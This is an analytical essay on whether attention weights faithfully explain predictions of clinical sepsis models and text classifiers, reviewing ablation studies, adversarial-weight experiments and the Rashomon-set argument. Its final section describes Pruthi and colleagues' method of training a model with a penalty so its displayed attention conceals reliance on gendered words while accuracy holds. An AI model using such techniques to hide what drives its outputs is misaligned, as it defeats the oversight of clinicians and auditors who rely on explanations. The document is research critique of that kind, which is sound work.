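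The logistic regression is the most damaging comparison for the attention network as a whole. Rosnati and Fortuin write that their model outperforms it on the new labels, but the model led in AUROC by between 0.3 and 1.7 points from six to three hours before onset, and the logistic regression was ahead from two hours onwards. On Moor's labels, the attention network had a clear advantage in AUROC only at five and six hours, and even there the logistic regression had the higher AUPRC (29.2 against 24.2 at six hours). For much of the task, then, the model's accuracy did not require either set of weights.

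Comparisons with other models also depend on the labels. On Moor's labels, MGP-TCN, which has a convolutional network but no attention, was 3.2 points worse than the full model six hours before onset and 4.7 points better at onset. Two other baselines, a plain logistic regression and a reconstruction of the commercial sepsis score InSight, replace the Gaussian process with hourly averages and fill gaps with the last value. On a smaller group of patients with more complete measurements, the full model easily beat both on the new labels. On Moor's labels, the plain logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the full model from six to two hours before onset.

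Rosnati and Fortuin respond to the result for α by saying that both sets of weights matter for interpretation and are "thus useful even without influencing the raw predictive performance". But in their own results, β did influence performance, as did α on Moor's labels. The claim is therefore in question only for α on the new labels, and the ablation alone can't establish whether it is sound there.

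### Why α could be redundant

Rosnati and Fortuin do not state what replaced α in the formula for the score, but the simplest substitute is the same constant for every hour. After retraining, β could then reproduce the effect of α by taking low values for every variable in an unimportant hour, since β, like the product αβ, lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose α is 0.1 at 9 a.m. and 0.5 at 2 p.m., and β for heart rate is 0.8 at both times. The products are 0.08 and 0.40. A model with no α can get the same two numbers by setting β to 0.08 and 0.40. Its predictions would be identical, but it would no longer have a separate weight for each hour to show a clinician.

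α cannot make up for the loss of β, because it gives every variable in an hour the same weight. If a constant replaces β, the score for each outcome adds up all the variables in equal proportions before α weights the hours. A high heart rate and a low platelet count could then cancel out, although both can be signs of sepsis. It is therefore unsurprising that removing β greatly reduces accuracy on the new labels.

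Many patients also had few hours of data for α to weight. If sepsis began 3.4 hours after admission, most of the 25 rows held no measurements, and weight on an empty row adds no measurement information to the score. But short records cannot be the whole explanation, because α also made little difference six hours before onset, when the remaining patients had longer records.

Redundancy does not explain the results on Moor's labels either. β was equally free to take over from α there, and AUROC still fell by up to 9.4 points. A network that could represent a solution may not find it in training. Hours may also have mattered more in Moor's labels, which tend to put the onset at a later and more general collapse, but Rosnati and Fortuin did not test this. They chose the settings of their model and its baselines by random search, so luck in the search may also account for part of any difference.

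### Equal weights in GARLIC

Wang and colleagues describe more clearly what replaced the weights. In their ablation of GARLIC, they combined the variables uniformly instead of weighting them. They kept the weights on hours, so the ablation tests only part of what goes into the model's explanations.

The table gives AUROC for this and the other ablations, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. Each seed gives the network different starting values, so the standard deviation shows how much accuracy varies when only those values change.

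| Removed | Replacement | PhysioNet 2012 | PhysioNet 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 91.0 ± 0.8 |
| Attention over variables | equal weights | 74.7 ± 4.9 | 89.3 ± 0.8 |
| Recurrent network | none | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 75.3 ± 3.7 |
| Flag for measured values | none | 84.9 ± 0.9 | 82.2 ± 1.9 |
| Time-dependent gap filling | variable's average | 82.2 ± 2.2 | 89.5 ± 0.3 |
| Separate encoder per variable | shared encoder | 85.0 ± 1.7 | 89.8 ± 0.8 |
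| Graph linking variables | none | 84.7 ± 0.8 | 88.4 ± 0.8 |
| Alternating training | joint training | 85.3 ± 1.8 | 90.1 ± 0.6 |

On PhysioNet 2012, replacing the attention weights with equal weights lowered AUROC by 11.7 points and AUPRC by 20.2. This is the largest loss in that dataset's column, although Wang and colleagues write that removing the recurrent network causes the largest loss. The loss is much too large for the choice of seeds to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. One standard deviation either side of the average AUROC loss gives a range of about 7 to 17 points.

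On PhysioNet 2019, using equal weights lowered AUROC by 1.7 points and AUPRC by 3.3. The drop in AUROC is about twice the standard deviation, so it is probably real, but removing the graph or the flag for measured values did more harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to varying sensitivity to "local temporal encoding", which is an odd explanation because the layer compares variables within the same hour.

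Missing data may partly explain this result. At a typical time step, only about two of the 36 variables in PhysioNet 2012 are measured, compared with about five of 34 in PhysioNet 2019. If all variables count equally, the values the model filled in will outweigh the few that staff measured, especially in the 2012 data. Attention could help by giving more weight to the measured values. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and the two datasets also differ in outcome and hospitals.

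Removing the mask that flags measured values produced the opposite pattern. AUROC fell by 1.5 points on PhysioNet 2012 and by 8.7 on PhysioNet 2019, where AUPRC also dropped from 55.3 to 33.6. On the 2019 sepsis task, the model's performance therefore depended far more on information about which measurements staff had taken than on learned weights on the variables. The ambiguity of a highlighted lactate is thus a practical concern for GARLIC.

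### Attention against averaging and concatenation

Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, compared attention with averaging and concatenation. They sorted the variables by organ system, turned each group into an embedding, and combined the group embeddings into one for each time step. Attention combines them with a weighted sum, while averaging gives every group the same weight. Concatenation places the embeddings side by side, so the next layer can learn how to use each one.

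The task was to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours in HiRID, an intensive-care dataset with 231 variables and a five-minute time step. Over five runs, AUPRC was 40.6 ± 0.4 with attention, 39.4 ± 0.2 with concatenation and 38.7 ± 0.4 with averaging. The differences are small but larger than the variation between runs.

Concatenation recovers 0.7 of the 1.9 points that averaging loses. It lets the next layer weight the heart and lung groups differently, but with the same multipliers for every patient. This suggests that some of attention's advantage over averaging comes from treating the groups differently, and the rest from adjusting the weights to the patient and the moment. The split is approximate because concatenation also gives the next layer more inputs and parameters.

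When Kuznetsova and colleagues searched for the best settings for each task, concatenation was most accurate for predicting death in HiRID, and averaging was most accurate for predicting death in MIMIC-III. These results conflict with their description of attention as consistently better than the alternatives. A developer who chose the most accurate version for those two tasks would have no weights on organ systems to show a doctor. The comparison covers only that one layer of attention, and the model would still contain other attention weights because the network that processes each group is a transformer.

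### Two models with less certain results

*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) predicts death from the diagnosis codes of successive visits in MIMIC-III and does not use vital signs.

The model has the same two kinds of weights as RETAIN, α for visits and β for the entries of each visit's embedding. The full model had an AUROC of 0.82, which fell to 0.79 without α and 0.80 without β. Replacing the model's embeddings, which encode medical knowledge about each diagnosis, lowered AUROC more, to 0.75.

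The full model's standard deviation over five seeds was 0.02, so the drop without β is no larger than the ordinary variation between seeds, and the drop without α is only slightly larger. Jafari and colleagues give no standard deviations for the reduced models and do not state what replaced the weights. Their other main measure, which puts more emphasis on catching patients who die, fell from 0.95 ± 0.01 to 0.91 without α and 0.92 without β. These drops are better evidence that the weights help, though they depend on where the team set the alarm threshold.

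The ablation of β also has little to do with the explanations that the model presents. To rank the diseases of a patient, Jafari and colleagues use the score

C(d, t) = αₜ‖e(d)‖

where e(d) is the embedding of disease d and ‖e(d)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula does not contain β. The embeddings stay fixed during training, so two diseases recorded at the same visit will always appear in the same order, whoever the patient is and whatever the model predicts. Only α can change from patient to patient, and it applies equally to every disease at a visit.

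*Deep learning-based Emergency Department In-hospital Cardiac Arrest Score (Deep EDICAS)* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts cardiac arrest and the need for resuscitation in an emergency department in Taiwan. One part of the model processes triage information, another processes six vital signs together, and six more process one vital sign each. A self-attention layer combines their outputs. When the team removed this layer, AUROC for resuscitation within the next hour fell from 0.790 to 0.769. They do not report variation across seeds or state what replaced the layer.

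The test set contained only 28 patients who needed resuscitation. AUROC averages over these patients, so moving one from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would lower it by 1/28, or 0.036. The reported loss of 0.022 is smaller than that.

Eight hours ahead, AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.540 when the weights were removed, but even fewer patients had records that long. The reported shares of cases caught are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven cases. If so, two patients moving from the top of the ranking to the bottom would account for the whole loss. The full model's result was also unstable, with an AUROC at eight hours of 0.521 under a different choice of training data.

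The results for cardiac arrest are more reliable, because the test set had 105 cases. Without self-attention, AUROC fell from 0.939 to 0.919 within an hour of the arrest and from 0.905 to 0.894 eight hours ahead. AUPRC fell more, from 0.518 to 0.442 and from 0.280 to 0.199.

Deng and colleagues also use the attention scores to rank the inputs for patients with cardiac arrest. The part of the model that processes all six vital signs together ranked first, yet removing it lowered AUPRC the least, to 0.483, compared with 0.359 without the parts for single vital signs and 0.326 without the triage part. These findings are compatible because the other parts use the same six vital signs, so after retraining they can make up for much of what is missing, even if the original model relied heavily on the removed part.

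### What determines the size of the loss

Architecture explains some of these differences. Attention is easiest to replace when another part of the model can do the same job, as β can for α in the sepsis model, or the next layer can after concatenation. It is harder to replace when removing it forces the model to treat unlike inputs alike, as removing β does in the sepsis model.

But the same architecture can give very different results. Setting GARLIC's weights equal reduced its AUROC seven times as much on PhysioNet 2012 as on PhysioNet 2019. In the sepsis model, the hospital and database stayed the same, but changing the rule for missing SOFA components turned a negligible effect of α into a loss of more than nine points. The rule changed which patients counted as septic and when their sepsis began, so it changed what the model had to learn.

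An ablation therefore measures how much a set of weights adds to one model's accuracy on one task, compared with a specific replacement. The evidence is strongest for GARLIC and the comparison by Kuznetsova and colleagues, which both specify the replacement and report the variation over repeated runs. It does not establish whether clinical models in general need attention.

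## Can weights explain a prediction if accuracy does not depend on them?

Rosnati and Fortuin kept α as an explanation even on the labels where their sepsis model was about as accurate without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, take the opposite view on text classifiers, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They compared six classifiers with versions trained with equal weights on every word. On two collections of news articles, equal weights lowered F1 (which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found) by less than 0.01, so they dropped both collections from their later experiments. On hospital discharge summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for telling chronic from acute anemia, so they kept those two tasks.

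Testing whether accuracy depends on learned attention weights is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it is weaker as an argument about a particular trained model. The ablation compares a model trained with learned weights to one trained without them. It measures how accurate the second model can become, while the clinician sees an explanation from the first. The first model's prediction can still depend on its learned weights, even if the second model is just as accurate.

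In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 90.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 0.8 points lower when they used equal attention weights throughout training and testing, and 6.3 points lower when they imposed equal weights on the network that had already learned its own. The original network depended on its learned weights, although a network trained without them could do almost as well.

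Vashishth and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weights of this kind do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. They argue that when the input is a single text, the attention layer works as a gate that controls how much of each word gets through. A patient's record is usually a single input too, so the argument would apply to most of the clinical models described so far. But a gate that passes most of one measurement and little of another still affects the prediction, as the loss of 6.3 points shows.

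### A case with two patients

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of sepsis by multiplying a heart rate term and a blood pressure term by their attention weights and adding the results. For each of two patients, the learned weights are 0.9 for heart rate and 0.1 for blood pressure.

| Patient | Heart rate term | Blood pressure term | Log-odds, learned weights | Risk | Log-odds, equal weights | Risk |
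|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.80 | 94% | 2.00 | 88% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 72% | 0.75 | 68% |

Patient A ranks above patient B with either learned or equal weights, so AUROC does not change. But equal weights lower A's predicted risk by six percentage points, and an alarm set at 90% would sound only with the learned weights. The explanation also changes, because heart rate supplies 96% of A's log-odds with the learned weights (2.7 of 2.8) and 75% with equal ones (1.5 of 2.0). Researchers have to compare predicted risks patient by patient to detect this kind of difference.

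Suppose both of A's terms are 3. Any two weights that add up to one then give log-odds of 3 and a risk of 95%, whether they are 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse, or equal. A display that gives heart rate nine times the weight of blood pressure would show a difference that had no effect on this prediction.

The weights still determine how much the risk would change if one of the terms changed. With the weights held at 0.9 and 0.1, setting the heart rate term to zero would cut the risk to 57%, while setting the blood pressure term to zero would cut it only to 94%. So the weights don't help explain why the risk is 95%, but they do show which measurement it is more sensitive to. A clinician looking at a heatmap could easily be asking either question.

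Recurrent networks often come close to the case of equal terms, because their hidden states point in similar directions. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. The result is 1 if all the states point the same way. For networks that read discharge summaries, it was 0.46 for anemia and 0.61 for diabetes, compared with 0.02 for random directions. If the states are nearly alike, very different weights produce nearly the same weighted sum.

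### Four causes of a null result

When removing the weights leaves accuracy unchanged, there are at least four possible reasons, each with its own check.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant measurements | Keep the attention layer and retrain without the measurements that had the most weight | Accuracy holds until their substitutes go too |
| Nearly uniform weights | Measure how even the learned weights are | They are almost equal |
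| Compensation in retraining | Set the weights equal in the trained model, without retraining | Accuracy falls |
| Too few runs | Calculate a confidence interval for the difference over repeated runs | The interval includes losses large enough to matter |

Checking the number of runs first makes sense, because the other three causes explain a result that may not be real. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. In an equivalence test, researchers choose beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, for instance 0.01 of AUROC. They conclude that two methods are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually the 90% interval) lies within that margin.

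Knopov earlier compared two training methods, with two runs of each, and found AUROCs within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not establish that the methods were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai calculate that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs of each.

The same reasoning applies to α. The ± figures for the sepsis model's AUROC three hours before onset on the new labels are 1.2 with α and 0.8 without it. If these are standard deviations between runs, a standard approximation gives about 18 runs of each version for an 80% chance of showing that the two versions' AUROCs are equal to within one point. More runs would not remove the uncertainty from having few patients in the test set.

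Nearly uniform weights are the easiest cause to detect. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding*, studied two attention models that classify recordings of brain activity. They calculated the entropy of the weights,

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

and divided it by log m, where m is the number of items. The result is 1 for equal weights and 0 if one item has all the weight. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47. In all six combinations of model and dataset it was above 0.998. Training the models with equal weights changed their scores by at most 0.36 points on average over ten seeds, which is unsurprising, since the learned weights were already almost equal.

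The design of the two models limits each weight to about 2.7 times any other, but this does not fully explain the result, because the weights for three items could still have been 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Wang, Lyu and colleagues also caution that their intervals do not establish equivalence. One interval runs from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 1.23.

Entropy is less informative for long hospital records. In the earlier example of a day with two lactate tests and 288 heart rates, each lactate had more than seven times the weight of a heart rate, but the normalized entropy was still 0.99 because the heart rates shared nearly all the weight equally. Researchers would also need to look at the ratios between weights.

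The sepsis model's input data are redundant. They include both prothrombin time and INR, which laboratories calculate from prothrombin time. They also include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, and the first two give a good estimate of the third. The Gaussian process adds to the overlap. In one example from Rosnati and Fortuin, it uses blood oxygen readings to extend a single INR result into a full curve.

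A model given both INR and prothrombin time could put its weight on either and be equally accurate. If it relied on INR, a high weight on INR could be a faithful explanation, even though the model could do as well without it. Retraining without INR would probably not reduce accuracy, which could mean either that INR is redundant or that clotting is irrelevant to the task. Retraining without both tests would help distinguish these cases, because accuracy should then fall if clotting matters and no other variable provides the same information.

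Compensation means that other parts of the network learn to do what the missing weights would have done, as β could for α. The film review experiment is a clear example. Wiegreffe and Pinter found further evidence with a simpler network that processes each word without using the words around it. On the diabetes task, this network's F1 was 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the weights a recurrent network had learned. The recurrent network lost only 0.069 F1 with equal weights. It could probably make up for much of the loss by using context, which the simpler network could not.

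Setting the weights equal without retraining is also an imperfect check, because later components of a trained network can adjust immediately when an earlier one is disabled (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026). The change in output may then understate what the disabled component was doing. In the sepsis model, only addition and a final softmax follow the weights, so nothing downstream could compensate. Setting α equal in the trained model would therefore be an unusually clean test, but Rosnati and Fortuin do not report doing this.

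These causes can also occur together. If setting the weights equal in the trained model lowers accuracy and retraining restores it, the new model may still use the same measurements with different weights, or it may have switched to other measurements that carry the same information.

### Why a large loss can mislead

A large loss of accuracy shows that the predictions depended on the weights, but not that the highest weights mark the most important inputs. Vashishth and colleagues also tested a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Equal weights lowered its accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, even when the network was also trained with them. They take this as a sign that attention is crucial to this task and that interpreting the weights is more reasonable here.

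The network's design suggests a simpler explanation for the size of the loss in accuracy. The classifier receives a weighted sum of the words in the first sentence only. The second sentence affects the answer only through the weights, so with equal weights the network cannot use it and does about as well as random guessing among three answers. The experiment shows that the weights carried essential information, but they could have done so while highlighting unhelpful words.

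A clinical model can use its weights in a similar way. In RETAIN, the order of a patient's visits reaches the prediction only through α and β, so removing both would hide the order from the model. A loss of accuracy would then show that order mattered, but not that the visit with the highest weight mattered most. If GARLIC needs attention mainly to discount filled-in values, making the weights equal would greatly reduce accuracy even if the original weights ranked the tests staff actually performed almost arbitrarily.

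Disabling part of a trained model can exaggerate that part's importance for a different reason. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, removed blocks from networks that label positions along a genome. On simulated data, removing the blocks after training lowered accuracy by 0.351, but training without them lowered it by only 0.042. Each block also contained a normalization step that gave the network a summary of the whole sequence. Removing the blocks after training cut off much of that summary, whereas a network trained without them learned to get it from the remaining normalization steps. When the normalization did not span the sequence, the two drops in accuracy were nearly the same. Tian concludes that disabling a part and retraining without it measure different things. Neither shows which input mattered to one patient's prediction.

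### Choosing the more readable model

Even if the checks are complete and α adds nothing to accuracy, one could argue for keeping it because a hospital with two equally accurate models should use the one its doctors can interpret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known general argument of this kind. It disputes that interpretability usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables, and considers a rule against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well.

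The choice arises because many datasets allow a large number of good models. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, which contains every model f whose training loss is within a margin ε of that of the best model f*:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a set of about equally accurate models as an opportunity to choose one for qualities other than accuracy. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), when many methods perform about equally well on a dataset, this set may be large and is then likely to contain a simple model. The new sepsis labels fit this description, since the full model, the version without α and the logistic regression were all within 0.6 AUROC points of one another three hours before onset.

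But this argument does not support keeping α. If we prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models, logistic regression is the better choice, since its coefficients are the same for every patient. The version without α is also at least as readable as the full model. It still has a score for each variable at each hour, βⱼₖyⱼₖ, and the scores for an hour add up to that hour's contribution. It lacks only α, which Rosnati and Fortuin report is generally small for early hours and grows towards the time of prediction. If that pattern holds for most patients, the doctor mainly learns from α, for each prediction, that recent measurements counted more.

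Rudin's argument does not extend to every model that produces a heatmap. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that people can follow what it computes. The paper uses attention maps as an example of a poor explanation, showing a photograph of a dog for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network attends to but not what it does with the information there. The sepsis model computes separate weights for "sepsis" and "no sepsis", so its developers could check whether the two sets differ.

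The main objection to choosing a model for its readability comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who warn that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful. Readability is of little use without faithfulness. If two models are equally accurate, the one with the clearer display could even be more dangerous, because doctors would be more likely to trust it.

Two models can make the same predictions but reason differently, so α is not unfaithful just because a model without it makes the same predictions and gives a different explanation. In Rudin's example, a model that uses race could closely imitate the predictions of one that uses age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both, but the two models would be doing different things. The version of the objection that would call α unfaithful on these grounds assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in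 the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind some tests of faithfulness, but do not defend it.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that equally good models can differ dramatically in their predictions for individuals and in which variables they rely on. Choosing the more readable of two equally accurate sepsis models might therefore change which patients set off the alarm, and the explanations would apply only to the chosen model. Even if it relies on lactate, another equally accurate model may not, so the weights cannot establish that lactate is essential for predicting sepsis.

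### When the argument works

Readability is a good reason to prefer one of two equally accurate models if three conditions hold. First, the developers have done enough runs to show that any difference in accuracy is too small to matter, and have compared the predicted risks as well as the ranking of patients. Second, tests on the chosen model show that its explanations are faithful, regardless of how well a version retrained without the weights performs. Third, the explanations give doctors information that a simpler model of equal accuracy could not.

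Mohankumar and colleagues come fairly close to meeting these conditions with a network trained to keep its hidden states different from one another. Its accuracy on the discharge summaries was similar to the ordinary network's (92.0% versus 92.3% for diabetes, and 90.1% versus 88.5% for anemia), but shuffling the weights changed its predictions much more. The weights' correlation with integrated gradients, a separate method that estimates each input's importance from how the output responds to it, also rose from 0.55 to 0.69 for diabetes and from 0.43 to 0.66 for anemia.

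Some of the other evidence is mixed. Mohankumar and colleagues had a second network pick out short passages that were enough to make the prediction. For diabetes, the share of attention on these passages rose from 74% to 83%, even though the passages became shorter. For anemia it rose from 61% to 74%, but the passages grew from 19% to 24% of the text, so they received no more attention for their length than before. The accuracy figures also lack any measure of variation between runs. Still, the evidence gives a reason to prefer one model's weights to another's, even if the weights don't improve accuracy.

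The case for α as an explanation is weaker on the new sepsis labels. The trained model may still have relied on α despite the accuracy results, and α multiplies every value in the score. But because β can take over α's role, a doctor who wants to know why the alarm sounded would learn more from the full contribution, αⱼβⱼₖyⱼₖ, than from α alone.

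## Can different weights give the same prediction?

In February 2019, the same month DeepSOFA and the heatmaps of Kaji and colleagues came out, researchers who study language models began to dispute whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they largely do not, and listed RETAIN among the papers that had claimed otherwise. They changed the weights inside trained models and found that the predictions often stayed the same, which makes it hard to argue that the original weights were the reason for those predictions.

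### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a text, and to determine whether one sentence follows from another. In their main design, an attention layer sits on top of a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions. If the weights were faithful, Jain and Wallace expected them to agree with other measures of which words matter, and expected different weights to produce different predictions.

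They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, and with the change in the output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the discharge summaries, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.38 to 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

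Most of the roughly 2,000 words in a discharge summary have nothing to do with the diagnosis, so any ranking orders them almost arbitrarily. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this lowers τ, but it should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much. They also tried a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, and τ rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers τ because its hidden states mix words together.

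To check whether different weights change the prediction, they kept a text's hidden states and reassigned its weights to words at random, 100 times, and recorded the median change in the predicted probability. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the probability within 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

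JSD(a, a′) = ½ Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ a′ⱼ log(a′ⱼ/mⱼ), where mⱼ = (aⱼ + a′ⱼ)/2

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights gives a JSD of 0.37.

In many texts, changing the attention weights made little difference to the prediction, even when a single word had held a large share of the weight. For example, a model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same probability. They argue that the two words cannot both have been the main reason for the prediction.

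Different weights can easily give the same weighted average, and therefore the same prediction. Suppose a sepsis model's log-odds are a weighted average of three terms: 2 for lactate, 1 for heart rate and 0 for temperature. Putting all the weight on heart rate gives log-odds of 1, or a risk of 73%. Putting half on lactate and half on temperature gives the same result with no weight on heart rate. Averaging more terms leaves more freedom to change the weights, because keeping the prediction fixed puts only one constraint on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point about film reviews, which average 179 words.

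When the evidence is concentrated in one term, that term's weight can vary little without changing the prediction. If the terms are 4, 0 and 0 and the log-odds are 3, the first weight has to be 0.75. It can vary only between about 0.70 and 0.81 if the risk is to stay within one percentage point. Jain and Wallace's results for diabetes fit this pattern. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only similar alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the predicted risk drops sharply without enough weight on them. For patients without diabetes, very different weights worked equally well.

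### Setting the highest weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (June 2019) used a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the remainder of the network. This tests only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that reach the attention layer, whatever those states contain. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in film, Amazon and Yelp reviews, choosing among five or ten possible answers.

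Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near-ties. But the changes were often small. In the models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the evidence is spread across sentences. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several of them.

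They then removed weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model that mixes information across words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

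This is what we would expect from the arithmetic of I-STraTS, since removing an item with a large weight aᵢ changes little if its term tᵢ is close to the weighted average. The weight alone contains no information about tᵢ, but the gradient with respect to aᵢ does, because in a model of this kind it equals tᵢ.

The results also depended on how far information had spread between words before the attention layer. With a recurrent network, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of a text's words to change its predicted class. They had to remove far fewer with a network that let each word draw only on its two neighbors on either side, and fewer still with one that passed no information between words before attention. There, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

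A change of class is a coarse measure, as Serrano and Smith concede. In a sepsis alarm, it would miss large changes in risk. If removing one hour lowered a patient's predicted risk from 94% to 60%, the predicted class would still be sepsis, but a doctor would want to know about that hour.

### Weights that a model could actually produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in August 2019. They had already used their test with equal weights to discard tasks that did not need attention, because replacing the weights on those tasks would prove little. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model. In a trained network, the weights come from a component whose parameters were learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for every text, with no guarantee that any network would compute such weights from the words.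 Attention might also offer *an* explanation without offering the only one, so the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much weights vary without an adversary. On single sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, the weights differed considerably from run to run for patients without the diagnosis. The adversarial weights for those patients are less striking because ordinary retraining also produces very different weights.

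Then they trained a complete network to act as the adversary, with the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

For a yes-or-no prediction, TVD is the difference between the adversary's predicted probability and the original model's. KL, like JSD, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. One set of parameters has to work for every text, so the adversary has much less freedom. The table shows the most accurate adversaries with an average JSD above 0.4.

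| Task | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in probability | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews, sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews, full | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These results partly support Jain and Wallace. A network can learn to make nearly the same predictions with attention weights that differ, on average, by more than the weights (0.9, 0.1) differ from (0.1, 0.9). Larger differences lowered F1 substantially for diabetes, to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, but F1 barely fell for full film reviews at a JSD of 0.615.

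Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest evidence for ordinary attention comes from giving the adversary's weights to their simpler network, which processes each word on its own. With the adversary's weights, the network's F1 was 0.503 for diabetes and 0.700 for full film reviews, compared with 0.753 and 0.905 with the original model's weights. On anemia there was no difference. They conclude that ordinary training puts something meaningful about the words into the weights. That seems right, but a test of whether weights help a second network doesn't establish whether they are faithful to the first. If the adversary relied on odd words, weights that described it faithfully would still be a poor guide for the simpler network.

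Later papers found limits to the arguments on both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary forced to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to exploit similar patterns and so end up with similar weights. It adds that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can tell whether a high JSD marks a deceptive explanation or just a different one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging pairs of sentences. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' finding that a model for judging sentence pairs depended heavily on attention.

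### Training a model to hide what it uses

In September 2019, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could make a model appear not to use certain words. They chose a set I of "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − Σⱼ∈I αⱼ)

The penalty is 0.69λ when the impermissible words receive half the attention and 0.01λ when they receive 1%. It applies only to the displayed weights, so the model can still learn to use those words in any other way that improves accuracy.

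One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, which Pruthi and colleagues had selected so that gender was a strong clue. A recurrent model with attention was 96.4% accurate and gave half its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." Without those words, accuracy was 93.3%. With the penalty, the model's attention to them fell to 0.08% and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The effect was clearer when the task was to identify gender itself, from biographies labeled by their pronouns. The penalty reduced attention to the pronouns from 97% to less than a millionth of a percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Deleting the pronouns reduced accuracy to 63%.

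The trick did not always work. When each input paired a film review with an irrelevant sentence, and every word of the review was impermissible, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT, a much larger network, stayed above 90%.

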